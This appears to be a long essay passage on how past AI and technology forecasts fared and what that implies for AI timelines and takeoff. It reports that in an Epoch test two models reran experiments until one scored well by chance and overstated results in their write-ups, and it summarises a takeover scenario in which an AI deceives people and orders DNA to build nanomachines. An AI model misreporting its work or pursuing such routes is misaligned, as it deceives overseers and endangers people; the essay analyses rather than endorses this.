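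The cluster of forecasts around 20 years, which people usually remember as proof that AI is always 20 years away, is weaker proof than it looks. In the exponential model used earlier, an advance with a median wait of 20 years still has a median wait of 20 years after a decade without success. An honest forecaster who thought AI needed one unpredictable discovery would therefore keep saying 20 years. One who thought it needed three, each with a median wait of 20 years, would start at 46 years, drop to 35 after the first discovery, and reach 20 only when one was left. From the start, Good's dates were about 20 years away. He and others like him seem to have treated AI as always one discovery away, which is the mistake one would expect from the experiments on combined events.

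### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge several forecasts without hindsight, to see whether a careful reader at the time could have picked the better ones.

One forecast was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name. Its organizers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted ten people to spend two months on making machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these. The forecast was very wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. It came from people who had built computers and knew what they could do, and it broke the problem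 into sensible parts.

The other was a 1965 RAND report by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, who compared AI to alchemy. He noticed a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he correctly expected it to continue. He explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous sentences, context and the unconscious way people recognize objects. Muehlhauser judged the report's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected it to be weak before reading it.

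Dreyfus then pushed his argument too far. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that in the long run people would have to consider non-digital machines. Digital computers now do most of what he thought would be hard for them. He was right that progress would stall on the programs of the 1960s, which followed rules written by people, but he did not foresee that digital computers could learn from examples instead.

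Shannon came closer to this in 1961. He suspected that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. This fairly describes an artificial neural network, though engineers run these as software on digital chips. These remarks were more useful, but they gave no date to check against the outcome. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from imitating the brain's neurons for a decade or two. A reader in 1965 would have had little reason to trust Dreyfus over the experts.

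### How many breakthroughs AI needed

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress that money and hard work reliably produce, from insight, which needs a new idea. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when they wrote. Moravec treated AI as grind, while McCarthy treated it as mostly insight.

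Researchers in the 1960s would have said that human-level AI required many separate insights. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divides the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He later recalled that his students spent about ten years on programs that each handled one aspect of ordinary thinking. By 1970, MIT's researchers were also concerned with combination, and their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* states that the most important difficulties lie in using many kinds of knowledge in one system.

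One family of methods, neural networks, advanced language, vision and reasoning. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers show it an example, measure how wrong its answer is, and nudge every value in the direction that reduces the error. They can use the same procedure for photographs and sentences. Anyone who treated language, vision and reasoning as independent requirements would have expected them to arrive at widely separate times.

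| Ability | Usual approach around 1970 | What worked | When it became good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | Hand-written rules for edges and shapes | Networks trained on labelled photographs | From 2012 |
| Translation and conversation | Dictionaries and grammar rules | Networks trained on text from the internet | From about 2016 |
| Reasoning | Searching through logical steps | The same language models, trained further on problems with checkable answers | From about 2024 |

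Deep learning needed a training method, fast chips and a large supply of labelled data. The basic way of training networks with several layers was widely known by 1986. Graphics chips, which could run it quickly, became easy to program in the late 2000s, about when the internet had made millions of labelled photographs available. Researchers who combined the three won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

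This history supports the view that forecasts come true late when they depend on several advances. The method achieved much less on its own for about 25 years, because the computers and data it needed were missing. A forecaster in 1965 had to account for the method, the computers and the data, but the people who promised AI in ten or twenty years had allowed for at most one of these.

It also supports the view that a shared driver makes advances arrive together. Cheap computing provided the chips and, by giving so many people cameras and internet connections, most of the data. It also helped with the method. Moravec noticed in 1998 that programs for reading print had relied on hand-made rules when computers ran 10 million instructions a second, and had begun to learn from examples once computers passed 100 million. Speech recognition had changed in the same way. Albright found a similar effect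 of falling computer prices in Kahn and Wiener's list. Once the chips, data and method were in place, vision, language and reasoning improved within about a dozen years of each other.

Both views can be right because one concerns the inputs to AI and the other the resulting abilities. AI needed several inputs, which delayed it, but its abilities shared those inputs and so arrived close together. The early forecasters listed the abilities, which were easy to name, and could not have known that progress depended on the inputs. Forecasters who now list the steps still missing may have the same problem.

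The count also depends on the unit used, as it did for weapons in Project Hindsight. "One family of methods" includes many inventions. One of them is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017 and others soon used for images. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody knows how many more inventions it needs.

### Why robots are behind

Robots use the same learning methods but have gained less from them. The internet holds a huge amount of text and pictures but very few records of how hard a hand should grip a cup, so companies have to collect that data by operating robots. Motors, joints and batteries have not become cheaper nearly as fast as chips. A robot's failed attempt also takes time and can break something, while a language model can fail at a mathematics problem thousands of times quickly and without damage.

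Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares what AI researchers expected in a 2016 survey with what happened. They expected AI to answer open-ended factual questions by 2026, and it did so in 2022. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so when the article appeared. Their forecasts were too cautious for question answering, where the shared driver was strong, and too optimistic for laundry folding, where it was weak.

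Moravec explained in 1993 why physical skill would be hard for robots. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, he argued, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand, so people badly underestimate how difficult the older skills are. He nevertheless expected capable robots by 2010.

Simon did better on this point. Critics still quote against him his 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. But Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

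## What the record implies for AI timelines

Simon's exception for jobs in rough surroundings still matters to AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters who include plumbing and nursing must predict when there will be capable robots as well as capable software, so they will usually name a later date than those who include only work done at a computer. Recent forecasts range from "probably in 2027" to "less than 1% likely by 2043". Part of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from different definitions of the ability being forecast.

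### Ten requirements and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the fullest case that too many things have to go right for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive by 2043. Both worked in the field, Allyn-Feuer on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest about the chance of AGI by that date. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and put the human cost at $25 an hour. An AI that outthinks everyone but costs $1,000 an hour doesn't qualify, and neither does a cheap one that excels at some jobs but can't do others.

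They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They invent a way for it to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
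| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is about 0.4%.

Learning speed gets only 40% because of the deadline. If the right algorithm appears in 2038, engineers will have about five years to train it in nearly every human job. A Go program can practise millions of games quickly because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. Sanders contrasted this with driving, where simulations are imperfect and crashes are expensive, so companies have to run fleets of cars with human supervisors. He also found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor through massive trial and error on children.

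The cost step has the lowest figure because the forecast assumed that computing had to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Sanders pointed out that plenty of people around the world would control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them to do it. That suggests the robots' bodies are inadequate too, so better software alone wouldn't be enough.

The last five figures are the chances that such events won't push transformative AGI past 2043. According to the paper, most wars and depressions would not delay it that long.

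### Which steps drive the answer

| Change to the published figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailment of any kind | 1.1% |
| Algorithms and fast learning both certain | 1.7% |
| Cost step raised from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Algorithms and fast learning certain, cost step at 80% | 8.3% |
| The same, with robots and chips at 90% each | 24% |

The cost step matters most, but even if it were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 2.5%. A reader would have to disagree with the paper about several steps to get near an even chance, which requires an average probability of about 93% per step.

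Sanders argued that the low product reflects uncertainty, since none of the ten figures is extreme. This defence is weak, because multiplying ten moderate probabilities can produce a very confident forecast. Someone who knew nothing about any of the steps and put each at 50% would get 0.1%, and so would be almost certain that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043.

### The replies

Several readers accused the paper of the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had tried to avoid it by using conditional probabilities and steps general enough to cover many designs. For example, they expected much lower chip production in a world that wasn't heading for transformative AGI.

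The more useful replies looked for particular mistakes. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a 30% chance of derailment by war was too high, because Taiwan would matter far less once companies had massively expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the forecast might have relied too much on where factories are today.

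Ngo also noticed that the list has five ways for progress to go unexpectedly badly and none for it to go unexpectedly well. He suggested adding an international race, an expensive early AI that makes the remaining breakthroughs itself, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting progress back on course, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Ngo made up the 5% to illustrate the point, but even 1% each would give about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

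Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that success at one step can make up for failure at another. A better algorithm needs less computing, so it can succeed with fewer or more expensive chips. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring every one of the five to be above average. The sum has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five will be is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

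Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional. That doesn't answer the objection, because the five quantities in Christiano's example are independent and conditioning changes nothing. The mistake is in requiring each of them to pass. It is a serious problem for the steps on algorithms, cost and chips, though less so for robots, since no amount of cheap computing gives a robot a better hand. (Christiano thought a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies.)

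He was also sceptical of the cost estimate. On his reading, it assumes the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. He argued that AI already matched people at a range of visual tasks with a tiny fraction of that computing power, which would be very surprising if the estimate were a good guide. Sanders denied that the paper assumed an AI must imitate neurons precisely, and Christiano withdrew part of the criticism after finding that the paper allows for AI far more efficient than a brain.

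Jeff Kaufman defended the method again, as he had after Yudkowsky attacked his cryonics estimate. Businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of visitors who pass each stage of a purchase, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure those shares from thousands of earlier customers, while forecasters of transformative AGI have no earlier cases to measure.

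### What has changed since 2023

As of December 2026, the paper's 40% figure for fast learning looks much too low for work at a computer, because models can practise mathematics and programming on huge numbers of problems in parallel, with software checking the answers. The figure is still defensible for swimming lessons and nursing.

The 16% for cost also looks too low. When a model can do a task well, it usually does an hour's worth of human work for far less than $25. But the step covered nearly all tasks, including those that no model can yet do at any price. The same uncertainty applies to algorithms. Existing methods have gone further than many people expected, but nobody has shown that they are enough for everything people are paid to do.

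Self-driving cars were one of the paper's main examples of slow progress. Christiano admitted that he had been too optimistic about them. In 2017 his median forecast was that people could hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but the actual number was at most one. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, which weakens the example, although they took years longer than he expected.

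Robots and physical production have changed least. Cheap robots that can do most manual jobs don't exist, and chip factories and power stations still take years to build. Regulation may have become a bigger obstacle, since people inside and outside the AI companies are now calling for a slowdown.

If the steps for algorithms and learning both rise to 90% and the cost step rises to 70%, with the rest unchanged, the paper's method gives about 6%, or 10% with robots left out of the definition. These updates are guesses. They also don't correct for trade-offs between the steps, so the true chance should be higher. The list is still useful for showing what has to happen before AI can do nearly all work, but 0.4% is not a credible estimate of how likely that is.

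### Forecasting from trends

The opposite argument is based on extrapolating measurable quantities, not on a list of requirements. The most successful forecasts in Albright's and Mullins's collections used the same method.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures one such quantity, the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this measure at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. The tasks get about 3.3 times longer each year at the older pace and about 6.5 times longer at the newer one.

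To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to know what task length would mean that AI had automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged this requirement as a huge weakness of their own forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They could not say what that length was, or whether any finite length would be enough. They came to prefer a measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the group estimates how often that gain doubles. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it relies on people judging how much faster they have become.

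In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. It found that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

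*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from these figures that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). It then used several methods to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. It defines that arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

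| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Models' skill at choosing which research to do, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that employees report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
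| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from one company and several depend on the same estimate of its acceleration. They could all fail together, like NASA's nine forecasts about radar. Most of METR's tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, which much research lacks.

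The group's own dates have moved a great deal. In April 2025 its scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. By that December, improvements to the modelling had moved the group's median for full automation of coding three to five years later, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly changed in August and moved sharply earlier in November.

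The group was sensible to change its forecast when evidence arrived, and it had always said it could not confidently predict a specific year. But in August even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred in November. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong about the next three months. Both possibilities are reasons to put wide margins around the new dates.

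### How the date depends on the milestone

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several events that people call by the same name when they discuss timelines, including the arrival of a system with a particular ability, AI taking over AI research, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change course. Even people who agree about the technology can give dates for these events that are years apart.

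The table compares four milestones. The third column gives a rough count of what each needs beyond the AI of late 2026, and researchers would disagree about those counts.

| Milestone | Forecast | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) | Greater reliability on long projects |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | The same, plus good judgment about what to research |
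| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) | The same, plus good judgment in fields where answers are hard to check |
| Transformative AGI | 0.4% by 2043 (2023) | The same, plus cheap robots and far more chips and power |

The first date is later than the second only because the forecasts are seven months apart. The first three milestones need one to three advances, all in software and all likely to benefit from more computing. Transformative AGI also has manufacturing requirements, which cheap computing does much less to meet.

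Lifland and colleagues describe the third milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. They think it could follow the second within months, because AI systems that do research would help to build it. Without that help, developers would need good data or some way for the AI to practise in hundreds of professions, and the early date would be hard to defend.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting to one report after ignoring months of similar evidence.

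Even one milestone can have more than one definition. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a superhuman AI researcher to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for many copies to run. The November definition depends on which of two teams a company would prefer. That will be awkward to score, because a real company will probably employ both people and AI and never have to choose between them.

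### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best recent check on AI forecasts, a tournament held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in particular risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. They tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, and these cover subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

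The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. Four of the questions were about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, and reading long texts, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

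| Test | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected it to take 13 years, and it took three. Their error was proportionally larger than Simon's on chess, and in the opposite direction.

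Most of the checked AI questions covered only three years, so they are not long-range forecasts. Each also measured a single ability, and the same language models, given more computing and better training, improved on all four tests. The four results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. The same participants were not generally pessimistic about technology, since they expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap green hydrogen, both of which depend on building expensive equipment.

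### Whether recent surprises outweigh the older delays

Other forecasters have made the same mistake since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little, experts had expected somewhat too little, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

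Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Forecasters who started from a detailed story of rapid progress expected too much that year, while those who started from ordinary experience expected too little.

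For AI that works at a computer, the recent forecasting record should count for more than the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Forecasters can now measure working models, and the method, chips and data that Simon and Minsky lacked now all exist.

The older pattern is still relevant to forecasts of AI that can do nearly all work. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that researchers can score, and companies can train models on any task they can score. AI may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than in jobs where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Language models came earlier than AI researchers expected, but household robots are already later than they expected.

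An error as large in proportion as those in older forecasts would also add fewer years to a date that is close. If an event predicted in November 2026 to be a year away takes four times as long as predicted, as Simon's chess forecast did, it happens in late 2030. That would be a large error for a forecaster but would make little difference to a government that needs a decade to prepare.

However, delays don't always grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and the median wait for that idea is 20 years, then the date slips by roughly 20 years, however close it seemed. The most important disagreement about near-term timelines is probably whether the AI of late 2026 lacks such an idea, and old forecasts provide little evidence about that.

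The record is more informative about claims that AI will do nearly all paid work soon after it outperforms the best researchers. That would require robots, factories, power and millions of employers changing how they work. Similar requirements delayed the picture telephone and the developments forecast in space. The record also counts against extending today's trends for another 20 years, as Kurzweil did with computer hardware, without asking what will sustain them. It also counts against treating a long list of requirements as proof that something is nearly impossible, since cheaper computing has often met several requirements at once.

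Evidence from inside AI companies is more useful for judging the narrower claim about 2027 than any historical hit rate. Researchers could test whether models choose good experiments on open questions, and whether progress slows when staff work without AI. The claim assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If companies or governments do, a missed date will not show whether the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

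## What the record implies for AI takeoff

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the physical world could take much longer to change. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the speed of that change. Some takeoff forecasts cover only software running on existing chips. Others also include factories, robots and even molecular machines following within years or weeks, so they depend on several breakthroughs, as O'Neill's forecast of space colonies did.

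### What each stage requires

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two papers in 2025 that divide takeoff into stages. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or helping to build more chip factories. Each kind of progress would make AI systems better at producing more of it. The paper suggests that together, the three could increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. It also argues that if progress in software alone stalls, better and more plentiful chips could still set off a takeoff that starts more slowly.

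Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* covers the rest of the economy. At first AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, follows the same sequence and argues that runaway growth is more likely in physical industry than in software. One reason is that a robot factory can double output by building a copy of itself, while software improves only when somebody finds a new idea.

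The table gives a rough list of what each stage needs.

| Stage | Needed besides AI that can do research | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | Existing chips | Experiments and training runs |
| Better chips | New designs, and factories able to make them | Testing and retooling |
| More chips | New factories, specialized machines and power stations | Years of construction |
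| AI-directed workers | Willing workers, phones or headsets, ordinary factories | Hiring, retraining and materials |
| Robot factories | Robots for nearly every physical job, including mining and making robot parts | Building the first generation |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Reactive tools, error control, machines that copy themselves | Unknown, since nobody has shown that the chemistry works |

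### The case for rapid physical power

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, think an AI could skip most of this list. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Such an AI would think far faster than people, and it could use the internet to earn money and to get people to do physical work for it by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. It could also find technologies nobody has thought of. They consider advanced nanotechnology a plausible result, because living cells are molecular machines that already copy themselves using sunlight and common materials.

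In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky sketched how this might begin. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then gets somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple factory, which builds better machinery. This is close to the staged plan Drexler proposed in 2003, but it compresses the decades of laboratory work into a very short time.

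The history of nanotechnology gives two reasons to doubt the short time. First, a superintelligent AI would presumably help most with design software, but the reactive tools are much further behind. Second, software for predicting protein shapes learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years, and nobody has a comparable collection of reactions between a tool tip and a surface. An AI could calculate some of those reactions from quantum mechanics, but exact calculations take too much computing power for all but small groups of atoms. Approximate calculations are sometimes wrong, and the AI would have to run experiments to find out which ones.

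The main crux is probably how many experiments are needed. Drexler expected advance design to make cell repair quick to develop once assemblers existed, and Yudkowsky's sketch extends that assumption to the assembler itself. A very capable AI would surely need fewer experiments than people do, but no past case shows how far thinking can replace experiments in a field where the basic measurements don't exist.

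The book's conclusion doesn't depend on nanotechnology, however. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to saying that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, which anyone can predict without knowing the moves. In their fictional scenario, the AI relies on people and robots well before it has molecular machines. Because the argument allows for several routes, the failure of any one technology to arrive does little to weaken it. But every route requires either obedient people or capable robots first, because as long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity.

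### Research as a shared driver

The best reply to the historical comparison is that the researchers in every past case were human. There were never enough of them to work on every missing component at once, and progress on one component rarely helped much with the others. AI that can do research would speed up work on all the components. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect very rapid progress even if AI can't improve its own software and the supply of computing power stops growing.

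The three-component example from probability theory, with a median wait of 20 years for each component and about 46 for all three, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 70% of each wait is research, which AI makes s times as fast, and the other 30% is construction, testing and other work that nobody can speed up. Then

new wait ÷ old wait = 0.3 + 0.7/s

If research runs five times faster, every wait shrinks to 44% of its original length. The median wait for each component falls from 20 years to about 9, and the median wait for all three falls from 46 years to about 20. With unlimited research speed, waits shrink to 30% of their original length, and the median for all three is still about 14 years. Going from a fivefold speed-up to unlimited speed therefore shortens the median wait for all three by only about six years, compared with 26 years for the fivefold speed-up itself.

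All three components together still take about 2.3 times as long as one, but a forecaster who ignored the other two would now be about 11 years too early, compared with 26 before.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the example | No speed-up | Research five times faster | Unlimited research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 46 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| One component is only 30% research | 46 years | 25 years | 20 years |
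| Each component has to wait for the one before | 77 years | 34 years | 23 years |
| The part that can't speed up always takes six years | 38 years | 12 years | 6 years |

One slow component delays a takeoff considerably, and having to develop the components in sequence delays it even more. If robots have to exist before anyone can build the factories, and the factories before anyone can make the molecular tools, the waits add up.

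The last row is the most favourable to a fast takeoff. The basic example treats construction and testing as no more predictable than research, so both could take unusually long. But a chip factory takes a few years to build, and its owners know roughly how many. If all three components have a predictable six-year physical phase and the phases overlap, unlimited research speed would make all three ready within six years.

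All these versions start when AI begins to speed up research, so any wait before then must be added. The 30% is also a guess. AI might reduce it by choosing designs that existing factories can make, much as the transistor removed the need for a resident crew on Clarke's satellites. It should be much higher for some products, such as videotex, which needed hardly any research by 1983. Faster research wouldn't have put modems in American homes.

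### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research is the one field where outsiders have tried to measure the speed-up. The AI Futures Project's new dates rest on the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

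METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers did describe early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This may be the most important finding for takeoff, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

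*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a twofold gain in overall AI progress implies about a tenfold gain in the work that researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times because the measurements are uncertain. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the labour needed rises with the square of the gain in software progress, to 4 to 9 times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's final estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported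 about 12 times.

Cotra takes this as a sign that takeoff could be very fast, since AI has already multiplied researchers' output so much and is still improving. By the same arithmetic, though, making overall progress five times as fast would require software to improve seven to nine times as fast. That would take 49 to 81 times the labour, and more if ideas get harder to find. AI can supply enormous amounts of labour, but running each copy uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

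It also makes the fivefold speed-up in the three-component example look hard to achieve. If laboratory equipment matters as much as labour and the amount of equipment doesn't change, making research five times as fast would take 25 times as much labour.

### When AI works alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent something without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access, and had to develop a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. That method came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

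Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its result, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

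This was a single, hard task. Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human teams trying to beat a strong baseline would probably fail too. But other evidence points the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

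These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because METR measured people working with AI. People still choose most of the important ideas and catch the mistakes. If AI made 90% of research work instant and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research could go at most ten times as fast. A self-sustaining takeoff requires AI to do the remaining 10% too.

Even then, progress might not speed up. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the pace of research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it approaches some physical limit. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer, and progress slows. A modest difference in r decides the outcome.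 Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

### Robots, factories and trials

The physical stages depend less on ideas, so economists can use existing industries to estimate how fast they might go. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and works out how fast the whole system could copy itself if labour were free. In a podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), he also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. A reader who reposted the interview objected that Binder had shown such growth to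 be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Drexler's work left the same question open, though Binder starts from machines that exist.

Binder's calculation assumes that robots can already do every physical job. Epoch AI finds that the production of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years on average, and that output can't rise far above this trend until new factories open. Few parts constrain production, mainly high-precision reducers, which are sets of gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong, accurate movement. Their supply limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

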